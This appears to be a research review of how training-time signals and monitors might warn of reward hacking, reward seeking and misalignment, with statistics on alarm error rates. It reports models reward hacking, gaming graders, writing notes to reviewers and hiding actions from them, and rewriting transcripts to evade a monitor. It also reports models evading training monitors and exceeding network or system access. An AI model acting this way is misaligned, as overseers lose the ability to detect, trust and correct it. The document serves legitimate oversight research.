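Measured against GPT-4o's judgments of the same answers, the monitor's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.91 for Falcon, 0.90 for Qwen and 0.76 for Llama when 5% of the training data showed hacking. F1 does not separate misses from false alarms. A score of 0.76 could mean that the monitor caught every hacked answer but 39% of its alarms were false, or that all its alarms were right but it missed 39% of the hacked answers. Another limitation is that these copies had learned hacking from examples rather than discovering it through reinforcement learning.

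Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, tested a monitor on a model that learned to hack through reinforcement learning. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, solved programming problems in an environment with three known flaws. A solution could return an object that compares equal to anything, end the program before the tests ran, or alter the test report. The instructions described and prohibited all three tricks. Before training, a manual check confirmed five hacked answers among 1,995. After 360 training steps, fixed rules flagged 970 answers as hacked.

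Ustaomeroglu and Qu built the monitor from the model as it was before this training. They had another language model write about 1,000 sample solutions. Some used an exploit, some considered one but rejected it, and some did neither. They ran these solutions through the original model and trained a small helper network on its internal activity. The helper condenses the activity up to each token into 128 numbers, one of which serves as the hacking score. They then applied the helper, unchanged, to the trained model's own answers.

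The monitor flagged an answer if at least 20 tokens scored above 0.7. It caught all 278 hacked answers and raised false alarms on 14 of the 275 others (5.1%). Ten of those 14 contained passages that a language model judge had linked to hacking, such as a plan to use an exploit in an answer that ended before any code appeared. The result is strong for a monitor prepared before the behaviour was common. But it comes from one trained model and one random seed for the monitor, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose the threshold after looking at the trained model's outputs.

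A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of a layer's activity at each token, did worse on the same test. But when Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the reinforcement learning and took reward away from flagged passages, the probe and the other monitor both kept hacking near zero in three runs each, with similar performance on the programming problems. A developer with limited computing power could reasonably start with the probe.

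A related, unlabelled version of the helper network moved towards hacking-related patterns before the first passage marked as hacking. However, this lead is measured in tokens within one answer, not in training steps.

To detect a shift in a run, a developer would have to track the share of flagged answers over time. With the error rates above, the monitor would flag 5.3% of answers when 0.25% were hacked, and 7.6% when 2.6% were. In a sample of 1,000 answers, random variation is about 0.7 percentage points, so the rise of 2.3 points should be noticeable. At 64 answers per step, collecting that sample takes about 16 steps. The comparison assumes the false-alarm rate stays constant, but a model that starts to consider exploits without using them could raise it.

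### Checkpoints of OpenAI's o3

The best evidence from a frontier model comes from saved versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. In March 2026, OpenAI reported on reinforcement learning meant to improve o3's capabilities, before any safety training. The model wrote that it was probably in an alignment test in 2% of such tests at the start of this training and 20.6% by the end, although the training contained no alignment tests.

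A wider category, which OpenAI calls metagaming, also increased. It covers any reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen that goes beyond the scenario the task describes. In one test, the model reasoned about hidden checks that might run after it submitted its code. Metagaming rose on both alignment tests and ordinary engineering tasks, but explicit mentions of being in an alignment test stayed at zero on the engineering tasks.

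Response length would not have revealed the change. In a test about falsifying a log, metagaming increased steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed roughly constant. Counting suspicious words would also have been difficult because the vocabulary changed during training. Terms such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" came to refer to whoever might be grading the model, and researchers noticed this only after reading extensively.

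The model's actions did not change as consistently as its reasoning. In a test of whether it would give a safety board falsified survey answers, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated but showed no significant net change. In many of the alignment tests, the rate rose or stayed similarly high. The rate of successful reward hacking in the training environments stayed very low. OpenAI found no sign of the broad, villainous misalignment that fine-tuning on bad advice can produce. If rising awareness had triggered an alarm, a developer who checked the alarm against the rate of reward hacking would have counted it as false.

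A second experiment on o3 suggests that something relevant had changed anyway. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for reward seeking, which they define as doing what the model believes its grader rewards, even when users or developers want something else. This differs from reward hacking, since a model can hack a reward with a memorised trick without thinking about the grader, and a reward seeker can behave well as long as good behaviour is rewarded.

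They took a checkpoint and made two copies. They trained one on invented articles and papers implying that graders reward a certain coding style while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. They trained the other copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The measure is

grader gap = how often the first copy uses the style − how often the second copy does

If the first copy uses the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. Having an authority on the other side matters because a model might adopt a style just from reading so much about it. Both copies read about both styles, so that effect should largely cancel out.

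The gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. It stayed small when the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and developers. In two honesty tests, the documents' claims about the grader also affected the late checkpoint's behaviour much more than the early checkpoint's. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), makes the more cautious claim that the increase occurred on some coding and alignment tasks.

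To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to an open model that other researchers had trained to reward hack. Its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. This supports the measure, but the gap changed far less in a weaker reward hacker built on another model.

The pattern may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. It differs from o3 in many ways, so the null result does not overturn the o3 result, but it means the evidence for the pattern still comes from one company's training run.

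Each reading of the grader gap requires fine-tuning two copies of the checkpoint and then testing both. That is too much work for routine monitoring, so the gap would be better used to check whether a signal that is easier to collect reflects a real shift.

### Why such traits spread

Training can make a trait more common without rewarding it, as long as the trait tends to appear in answers that earn reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to study natural selection. In its simplest form,

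change in a trait's share = covariance of trait and weight / average weight

where an answer's weight is the factor by which an update makes it more or less common, relative to the others. Suppose 10% of answers mention the grader and have a weight of 1.2, while the rest have a weight of 1. The average weight is 1.02 and the covariance is 0.018, so the share rises by 1.8 percentage points, to 11.8%.

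*Trait Hitchhiking* first tests the equation on a simple simulated model. Reward depended only on an action's quality, but the experimenters varied how often high-quality actions also had a second, irrelevant trait. The trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative. If no action displayed the trait at the start, it could not spread.

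The covariance between a trait and reward can be measured before the trait becomes common, so it could help forecast the trait's spread. A developer could, for example, label which answers in a batch reason about the grader, then check whether those answers earn more reward than others on the same problems. But small batches can miss a rare trait. If 1% of answers have it, more than half of 64-answer batches will contain no such answers.

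Reward seeking could spread because, unlike a trick for one environment, it is useful in many tasks. The blog post *Physics of RL* presents a toy model of this idea in which each episode either involves reasoning about reward or relies on skills specific to the task. Practice in one environment carries over to similar ones. When reasoning about reward starts with an advantage and transfers well, adding more varied environments eventually makes it dominant, even if it was rare at first.

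The result depends on strong assumptions, several of which the post calls unrealistic. For example, it assumes that getting better at a task directly does not help a model that reasons about reward, and that every episode is one kind or the other. A commenter adds that the analysis leaves out how hard each skill is to learn. The conclusion is a hypothesis about which runs are risky, and it gives no threshold for an alarm.

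The starting model also matters. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* emphasises a rich-get-richer effect. A behaviour that appears in 1% of early answers gets ten times as many chances to earn reward as one that appears in 0.1%, so it can become dominant even if both would earn the same reward when tried. Measuring how often a model attempts exploits before reinforcement learning starts may therefore be one of the more informative checks, and it needs no data from the run.

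Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), written by researchers from four organisations, presents a more general framework called the "trait selection decomposition". It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. It could help developers find out why a trait is becoming more common and change the training accordingly. Like the Price equation, it requires someone to define the trait first.

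### What happens when training acts on the signal

Penalising a model whenever a working monitor goes off might teach it to avoid triggering the monitor while keeping the behaviour. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiments support the objection but also show that the form of the penalty matters. In one version, they added the monitor's score directly to the training loss, so gradient descent could adjust every trainable weight to lower it. With their main monitor, hacking eventually returned in all three runs. They then ran the 278 known hacked answers through each of these models at step 720, and none triggered the original alarm. The same was true of the linear probe and the other two monitors they tried.

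The main monitor still scored hacking tokens higher than other tokens about 99% of the time, but all the scores had fallen below the old threshold. Lowering the threshold might have let the monitor detect hacking again, although that would have required fresh examples of hacking.

In the other version, flagged passages lost reward, and no gradient passed through the monitor. After 720 steps, the main monitor and the probe still flagged nearly all the known hacked answers. This is encouraging, but the test used old answers, so it could not show whether the trained models had found new ways to hack that neither the monitor nor the fixed rules would catch. OpenAI gives a similar warning about metagaming: training against a model's written reasoning or against probes may only make the model better at avoiding detection.

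A safer policy is to keep the signal out of the reward. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic says it does not train against the monitoring it uses during reinforcement learning. Such a policy can fail by accident. Charnock and colleagues also report that a technical error at Anthropic made rewards depend partly on the model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes.

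Training already optimises some of the logged statistics directly. The KL penalty limits the model's distance from the starting model, and developers sometimes penalise length or reward high entropy. A flat curve for one of these statistics may therefore show only that the penalty or bonus is working.

Selection can also weaken a signal that never enters the reward. Suppose an alarm misses 10% of runs that turn to hacking, and the developer restarts training each time it goes off. If every run turns to hacking, there is a 65% chance that one of the first ten will pass without an alarm, and the developer would keep that run. Changing the environment after an alarm, such as by fixing the flaw in the scoring, avoids this problem better than trying another random seed.

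### When models recognise the tests

Calculating a miss rate requires knowing which runs really changed. Researchers usually decide this with behavioural tests, but the labels can be wrong if the model recognises the tests. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward seeker may score well on alignment tests because it is trying to satisfy the grader, so a good score does not distinguish it from an aligned model.

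Suppose researchers test an alarm on 20 runs, and the model shifts in ten of them. The alarm goes off in eight of those ten runs and in one of the other ten, so its miss rate is 20% and its false-alarm rate is 10%. Now suppose the model behaves well in tests in five of the shifted runs, including four where the alarm went off. The researchers will count those five runs as normal. They will still measure a miss rate of 20%, because the alarm caught four of the five shifts they know about, but they will also count five false alarms in 15 apparently normal runs. The false-alarm rate will look like 33%, and they might abandon a good signal.

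The error can also make a bad signal look good. If the alarm detects only the five shifts that show in tests, its true miss rate is 50%, but the researchers will record a miss rate of zero. Monitors trained on labels from the same tests are particularly at risk of this error, because they may miss the same shifts that the tests miss.

After safety training, o3 showed less metagaming and fewer misaligned actions in one test, but more of both in another. In the log-falsification test, the rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2% late in capabilities training to 0.7% in the released model, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI says the model may have learned to act well for good reasons, or may have learned not to write down its reasoning about oversight. In a test where a high score would supposedly block the model's release, misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8% over the same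 period, and metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%.

Contrastive experiments partly avoid this problem because they can work even if the model notices it is being tested. They change what the model believes about the grader and measure whether its behaviour changes to match. A developer could use them to label a few checkpoints from each run, then check whether a signal that takes less compute to measure moved before the grader gap did. Each reading requires two fine-tuned copies of the model, so there would be too few labels to estimate a low false-alarm rate precisely.

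## How often the alarms would be wrong

Few studies of early-warning signals report enough data to calculate how often their alarms fail. The table lists one alarm from each of the main studies. An empty cell means the study does not give the figure.

| Study | Event | Events | Misses | Runs or steps without an event | False alarms | Threshold fixed beforehand | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
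| Karlov and Kravatskiy, roughness of the loss | Loss spike | 23 | 0 | About 94,000 steps | About 23 | Yes | Two-layer transformer |
| Wang and colleagues, error of the linear rule | Grokking | 5 | 1 | 12 runs | 6 | Yes | Two-layer transformer |
| Xu, commutator defect on arithmetic | Grokking | 12 | 0 | 6 runs, plus controls without weight decay | | | 290,000 weights |
| *ILDR*, distance ratio on multiplication | Grokking | 8 | 0 | | | Yes, using one separate run | Small network |
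| Howe, previous-token head | Induction | 30 | 0 | 15 runs | 0 | Yes | Two-layer transformer |
| Nghiem and colleagues, seven trait directions | Emergent misalignment | 24 | 20 | 12 runs | 0 | Yes, using other datasets | 9 billion weights |
| Ustaomeroglu and Qu, internal monitor | Hacked answer | 278 | 0 | 275 answers | 14 | No | 20 billion weights |

The low miss counts for forecasts all come from very small networks. Only the last two rows concern misalignment in models with billions of weights. Of these, the fine-tuning monitor rarely gave advance warning, and the reward-hacking monitor was applied to answers the model had already written, so it was not a forecast.

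*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) probes a model directly during reinforcement learning and scores three components of a learned tendency to exploit its reward. The score led the hacking rate by about 40 steps. In a test on 200 checkpoints from before sustained hacking began, it also improved predictions of the hacking rate 20 steps later, compared with using the current rate alone. This is evidence that the score can forecast hacking, but if all 200 checkpoints came from runs that went on to hack, as the description suggests, they cannot provide a false-alarm rate.

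For several other signals, neither rate can be computed. The spectral alignment tests had one failing run and one stable run for each model, and the o3 checkpoints came from a single training run.

### What small samples allow

With no misses in 23 spikes, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 12%, the one-sided 95% upper bound. The dimension estimate missed one of the 23, so its bound is 19%. There were no misses in the 12 grokking runs in Xu's arithmetic experiments or the eight in *ILDR*, which gives bounds of 22% and 31%. Wang and colleagues' alarm missed one of five runs, so its bound is 66%.

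False-alarm rates counted by run are just as uncertain. Six false alarms in 12 runs could reflect a true rate from 25% to 75%, and none in 15 runs could reflect a rate of 18%. Karlov and Kravatskiy's rate is more certain because it covers so many steps. If their 23 false alarms were independent, the true rate was probably between 1.6 and 3.7 per 10,000 steps.

All these limits depend on the test cases resembling the ones a developer will meet later. Howe's alarm gave no false alarms in its first set of control runs, but gave one in every control run when the artificial language changed.

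### One real shift in a long run

Suppose a training run lasts 100,000 steps and contains one alignment-relevant shift. Nobody has measured an alarm for such a shift over a run of this length, so we can borrow the rates of the dimension estimate in the loss-spike test, which caught 22 of 23 events and raised 2.44 false alarms per 10,000 steps. Then

expected false alarms = 2.44 × 10 = 24.4

expected correct alarms = 22/23 = 0.96

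chance that a given alarm is real = 0.96 / (0.96 + 24.4) ≈ 4%

If only one run in ten contains a shift, the expected number of correct alarms per run drops to 0.096, and the chance that a given alarm is correct drops to about 0.4%. These rates come from tiny networks and a different event, so the example illustrates the arithmetic and does not estimate how an alarm would perform on a frontier model.

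About half of the alarms in the original test were correct. The alarm is no worse in the example, but the event is much rarer. Spikes occurred about once every 4,000 scored steps in the test, while the example has one shift in 100,000 steps. For half of the alarms in the example to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per 10,000 steps if every run contained a shift, and to about 0.01 per 10,000 steps if one run in ten did.

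Ordinary experiments have the same problem. *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values* gives an example in which a positive result has a 26% risk of being false if the hypothesis had an even chance of being true beforehand, and a 76% risk if it had only a 10% chance.

### What would change the odds

Requiring two signals to agree can help a great deal if their false alarms are independent. If we divide the 100,000 steps into 200 stretches of 500, a signal with 24.4 false alarms per run would raise one in about 12% of the stretches. Two independent signals would both raise a false alarm in about 1.5% of stretches, or three per run. They would both detect the real shift about 91% of the time, and about 24% of the joint alarms would be real.

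Real signals are unlikely to be that independent. Most of the best statistics in the loss-spike test come from the same loss curve, so they will probably often be wrong together. Signals can also disagree about real changes. *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems* (Gsell and colleagues, 2016) reports that at least some of four common indicators appeared in most of its freshwater case studies, but agreement among them was low. A rule requiring all four to agree would have missed many of the changes.

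Howe's combination of the previous-token head with an early rise in copying worked better because the two signals tended to fail in different runs. Together they raised no false alarms in ten runs where induction was impossible, and gave a median of 1,900 steps' warning in ten normal runs. Zero false alarms in ten runs is still consistent with a true false-alarm rate of 26%.

A developer could also compare the run with a second run that has the same settings but in which the shift does not occur. If a scheduled cut in the learning rate moves a signal in both runs, the difference between them should stay roughly flat. Ecologists have used this approach on whole lakes. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes an experiment in which they gradually added top predators to one lake over three years and monitored an adjacent lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered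 lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing.

One sister run may not be enough for reinforcement learning. *SimHack* (2026) points out that repeated runs of the same recipe can start hacking at different times, because both the model's attempts and the resulting updates involve chance. A developer would need several sister runs to learn how much such runs normally differ, which would be very expensive for a large model.

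A more practical option is to run a second check after each alarm, such as having another model read a sample of outputs. Suppose this check wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms and misses 10% of real shifts. False alarms would then fall from 24.4 to 1.2, and 41% of the confirmed alarms would be real. The developer would run about 25 checks over the 100,000 steps. Running the same check every 4,000 steps would take about as much work, so the alarm is worth having only if it finds shifts sooner than those regular checks would.

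Watching many signals at once produces more false alarms. The false-alarm rates of the 21 statistics that Karlov and Kravatskiy tested add up to about 50 per 10,000 steps. A developer who responded to every alarm could face up to about 500 false alarms in 100,000 steps, or fewer if some alarms coincide.

Choosing the signal after seeing the result is even worse. If 21 useless signals each have a 10% chance of bending shortly before a change in a particular run, and they are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one will bend. A researcher looking back at the run could mistake that signal for a precursor.

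Changes to the learning rate, batch size or training data can move many signals at once. Combining signals then does less to prevent false alarms, because the same change triggers them all. A developer can discount alarms around scheduled changes, but will then miss any shift in behaviour those changes cause.

### Studying only the cases that changed

The probability that a change was preceded by an alarm is different from the probability that an alarm will be followed by a change. Confusing the two is called the prosecutor's fallacy.

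*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) illustrates the fallacy with a California criminal case from 1968. A mathematics instructor testified that a randomly chosen person had less than a 1-in-12-million chance of matching the culprit's description, and the lower courts found the defendant guilty. But in a city of millions, several people might match, so the small probability did not establish guilt. The state's Supreme Court reversed the decision.

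In Xu's arithmetic study, the alarm similarly came before generalisation in all 12 runs that generalised. If each alarm were equally likely to come before or after, the probability of this result would be 1 in 4,096. This is strong evidence that the alarm comes first in networks that generalise, but it does not show how often the defect grows in networks that never generalise.

Selecting only cases that changed can even make a warning appear when the system was not gradually approaching a threshold. Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that tends towards extinction once it falls below a certain size. They kept conditions constant, so nothing was pushing the population towards a tipping point, but 266 simulated populations collapsed by chance. Variance and autocorrelation were more likely to trend upwards just before these collapses than in the simulations as a whole.

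This happens because a stable population can collapse by chance only after an unusual series of losses, which raises both statistics. The warnings don't count as successes, even though the populations did collapse, because each population was still more likely to recover at the moment of the warning. Boettiger and Hastings also fitted a specific model of an approaching tipping point to each of the 266 cases and detected none. They caution that this method may also be subject to the bias.

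Climate researchers are particularly vulnerable to this bias because they often have only one historical record. A 2008 study by Dakos and colleagues found rising autocorrelation before major climate shifts in ancient records, and Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes credit it with prompting much of the later research. Researchers can study known shifts to see whether a signal came first, but they also need long periods without a shift to find out how often the same signal is a false alarm.

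Researchers who study grokking also select runs. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) trained 1,000 networks on its first task, and 177 reached 95% test accuracy. Of those, 105 also had a long plateau and a sharp rise, and the paper analysed the first 30. This is a sensible way to study the mechanism of grokking, but it would be a poor way to test an alarm. An alarm that went off at the start of every run would be right in all 30 selected runs, but in only 177 of the original 1,000.

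### Measured error rates in lakes and beehives

Ecologists have tested warning statistics on records that include cases without a transition, and the statistics have mostly performed poorly. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, took plankton records from nine lakes and classified 44 series as leading to a critical transition and 242 as not. Most indicators did no better than chance, even though the researchers had prepared the data in the way that worked best for the lakes that changed.

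One machine-learning detector recognised 92% of the transitions in monthly data, but it correctly raised no alarm for only 20% of the series without a transition. In a set of 44 series with a transition and 242 without, those rates would give about 40 correct alarms and 194 false ones. About 17% of the alarms would be correct, compared with 15% if series were picked at random. A version trained on rescaled data recognised only 12% of the transitions but correctly raised no alarm for 77% of the other series.

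Testing a signal at a single threshold can make it look better or worse than it is. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings recommended plotting, for every possible threshold, the share of real changes caught against the share of uneventful cases flagged. The area under this curve is 1 for a perfect signal and 0.5 for one that does no better than guessing.

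*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) used this measure on temperature records from ten beehives, five whose colonies collapsed after mite infestations and five whose colonies survived. The areas for variance and autocorrelation were between 0.32 and 0.53. The average temperature did slightly better, at 0.57 for daily readings and 0.66 for readings every 20 minutes.

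The alarms were poor even though the threshold was chosen on the same ten hives. With average temperature and 20-minute readings, the rule eventually raised a lasting alarm in all ten. With daily readings, it missed two of the five collapses and still raised alarms in all five surviving colonies. Temperatures fell in both groups in autumn, much as a learning rate schedule can move a signal in both healthy and unhealthy training runs. Proverbio and colleagues note that warnings in healthy hives tended to come closer to this seasonal drop, so timing may help tell the two groups apart.

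Simulations suggest that short records are part of the problem. In the simulations, rising variance and autocorrelation became statistically detectable only after about 1,600 days. Training telemetry has an advantage because a program can record a reading at every step.

More data will not prevent every missed alarm. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) shows that even fairly simple ecological models can collapse without the usual warning signals. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe models in which recovery speeds up before a transition, so variance and autocorrelation fall. An alarm set to detect a rise would miss those transitions.

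False alarms can be systematic. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show warning signals although they have no critical transitions. A signal that precedes every real event can still give many false alarms. According to *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions*, variability rose strongly before every known market crash, but also on seven occasions when no crash followed.

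### A study that could measure the rates

Reward hacking is the most practical shift to study, because experimenters can plant a flaw in the scoring of some runs and fix it in others. Some of the control runs should include harmless events that might set off an alarm, such as a cut in the learning rate, a change of data or rapid honest progress. Otherwise the control runs could be too easy, as they were in Howe's first result.

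Researchers would need a reliable way to date the onset of hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one. The method measures the gap between the reward the model can exploit and a clean reward, and how common the shortcut is among high-scoring answers. A candidate onset is the first step at which both measures pass their thresholds. The paper's researchers fixed 12 pairs of thresholds in advance and chose the candidate that came up most often as the onset. Five of the researchers then checked the results without seeing information that could bias their judgement.

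Some runs with the flaw will not start hacking before training ends. *SimHack* treats the final step as the onset in these runs, which is reasonable for predicting timing. For error rates, these runs should form a separate group, like the grokking runs that Howe set aside because they ended too early.

The study should also vary the training recipe. *SimHack* found that changing the learning rate, the order of the tasks or the number of attempts per update could greatly alter when the same starting model began to hack. Models that hacked more often before training did not necessarily start hacking heavily sooner, so a model's initial hacking rate is a poor substitute for measuring the base rate.

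The researchers could use about 40 runs, half of them with a shift, to choose the signals and thresholds. They would then publish the alarm rule and apply it once to new runs, using only past readings at each step. Any signal should also beat both an alarm that always goes off at a fixed step and direct tests that take the same amount of computation.

The next table shows how many new runs they would need if the signal were good, missing 3% of shifts and raising a false alarm in 1% of uneventful runs.

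| Aim, with 95% confidence | New runs | Errors allowed | Chance that the good signal passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 10% | 29 with a shift | 0 | 41% |
| Miss rate below 10% | 89 with a shift | 4 | 87% |
| False-alarm rate below 5% per run | 59 without a shift | 0 | 55% |
| False-alarm rate below 5% per run | 124 without a shift | 2 | 87% |

The smaller samples would often reject a good signal because of one unlucky error. The larger samples total 213 runs, or about 250 including the runs for choosing thresholds. Public checkpoints cannot replace these runs. Howe found that all five Pythia model suites examined, with one run each, developed induction at about the same point, after 2.1 billion tokens.

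A signal that passed both of the larger tests would be useful if shifts are fairly common. With a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 5% per run, two-thirds of the runs with an alarm would contain a shift if shifts occurred in one run in ten, but only 15% would if they occurred in one run in 100. The study could not determine the base rate, because its researchers would have decided how many runs to give a flaw. A developer would have to estimate it from ordinary training runs, and even 20 of those without a shift would be compatible with a rate of 14%.

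The 89 runs with a shift should also cover many different flaws, and the researchers should test the alarm on flaws they did not use to choose it. If the runs contain only ten kinds of exploit, an alarm that catches all ten could still miss up to 26% of all kinds. That figure is more relevant than the miss rate per run to a developer worried about an exploit nobody has thought of.

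## What developers monitor now and where cheap signals could fit

Companies that train large models have to decide what to monitor before anyone completes such a study. According to their published accounts, they log numerical measurements to help keep training stable and, separately, use other language models to check the new model's writing for signs of misalignment. Statistics such as the weight norm could connect the two kinds of monitoring by triggering extra tests. At the error rates measured so far, those tests would take little computing power, but most of them would find nothing.

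### Stability and alignment

Stability monitoring, such as the K2 Team's records of loss spikes, is meant to catch runs that are failing to learn. A program can often respond automatically, for instance by restoring an earlier checkpoint, and the loss soon shows whether that worked.

Alignment monitoring has to detect when a model is learning the wrong thing even though training is running smoothly. Anthropic found an example during the reinforcement learning of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected customers in April 2026. The model sometimes got around network restrictions and downloaded data that let it skip the assigned work. It tried this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01% of episodes. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the successes raised the average reward by at most 0.0001, too little to notice on a reward curve.

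### Anthropic's review of training episodes

Anthropic found these attempts by reviewing several hundred thousand transcripts sampled from across much of the training. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, summarised the transcripts and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Researchers also read summaries and transcripts at many points during the run. The sample had to be large because 1,000 random episodes would have had only a 39% chance of including at least one attempt.

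Anthropic also checks its training environments (the tasks and their scoring) before a run starts. According to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company has not measured how well this check works, and some faulty environments got through.

Anthropic did test the episode monitoring, by running a key component on a set of realistic reward hacks. The component detected about 90% of them often enough that Anthropic would have rated them a severe issue had they appeared in training. It also reliably detected the datasets Anthropic tried from earlier research on emergent misalignment. Some of the hacks it missed were subtle, such as doing only the part of the task that would be graded, or stating a wrong answer so confidently that the grading model accepted it. The monitor also did not flag a hack that the prompt had described as permissible. Developers sometimes add such permission, called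 an inoculation prompt, so that a model that exploits a flaw in training does not learn to misbehave more widely.

This suggests a miss rate of about 10% for known kinds of hack. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate and does not say how many hacks it tried. The test also used hacks that were already in the transcripts, so it measured detection but not lead time.

Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite some of the transcripts to make the hacks harder to spot. After one attempt, detection rates fell by 1–60%, but every hack stayed above the threshold for a severe issue. When the model could see the monitor's reasoning and make up to 50 edits, it brought about 40% of the hacks below that threshold. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because it does not train models against this monitor.

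Monitoring led Anthropic to discard three days of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning in February, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it kept exploiting a reward for honesty by adding too many caveats. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned this and changed the training environments.

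By spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month and flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems such as exploitable rewards and broken tasks. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left faulty environments in training for longer.

Anthropic paused higher-risk environments in summer 2026 because of incidents in tests outside training, so the pause is not an example of a training signal giving warning. In July, the company reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by a Claude model in its own tests. Anthropic stopped reinforcement learning in the riskier environments for several weeks while it built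 a classifier to detect attempts to probe or escape them. Most of its reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes something closer to an alignment log. During reinforcement learning, another model rates whether transcripts contain reasoning about a grader that the prompt did not mention. At the start of the run, most of the long coding episodes contained such reasoning. When Anthropic separated the episodes by task type and length, the rate changed little over the rest of the run.

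An alarm would need the same separation. Suppose 60% of long coding episodes and 10% of all others mention a grader. If long coding episodes grow from 20% to 40% of the mix, the overall rate rises from 20% to 30%, even though the model behaves as before on each kind of task.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI reported in 2025 that its more capable reasoning models were better at exploiting flaws in their tasks. A person cannot practically review 10,000 lines of complex code for such exploits, so OpenAI proposed having another model read the trained model's written reasoning. OpenAI later built 13 evaluations, covering 24 environments, to measure how well an observer can monitor a model through this reasoning. It used them partly to study whether larger reinforcement learning runs make the reasoning less informative.

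OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", which is close to what OpenAI tracked across the o3 checkpoints. Like Anthropic's rating of grader awareness, this measure depends on what the model writes. A developer could measure it throughout a run, but a result in a system card does not mean that OpenAI did.

Charnock and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's commitment to include external evaluations in its risk assessments "as appropriate". Readers cannot tell from that commitment what the company monitors while a model trains.

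### Are developers already using internal statistics?

Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity on training episodes and, in a small number of them, found signs that the model was considering, without writing it down, how a grader would score its work. In one case, the model was considering how to hide certain actions from the grader. This measurement of the model's representations revealed something relevant to alignment during training, but Anthropic presents it as an analysis of particular episodes and describes no threshold or alarm.

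The *Alignment Risk Update* also mentions activation-based monitoring, which Anthropic says it does not train against. Its account of training monitoring does not explain what this monitoring measures or whether Anthropic compares the results over the course of a run.

None of the practices described above uses a weight norm, a gradient norm or a CKA score to flag a change in behaviour. Developers may still do this privately. Anthropic removed parts of the risk update to protect its intellectual property, and a company might well keep a useful training diagnostic to itself.

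### The error that exposed a model's reasoning

Anthropic tries to keep a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, out of the scoring so that the model does not learn to hide what it is considering. The technical error mentioned earlier gave the reward code access to this text in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes covered operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. Anthropic said in April that the error had also affected two earlier models, and that it did not know how much the error had changed Mythos Preview's reasoning.

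An alarm on the loss or the weight norm would have been a poor way to find this error. If the reward code had access to the reasoning from the start of training, there was no change during the run for an alarm to detect. A log of the reward code's input would be more useful.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* suggests having someone read 100 random inputs to the reward function. If 8% of episodes were exposed, such a sample would almost certainly include one. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes new estimates that Anthropic published in August and describes them as lower bounds. The last column gives the probability that a sample of 100 would include at least one exposed episode.

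| Model | Episodes with exposed reasoning | Chance of at least one in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | 99% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% |

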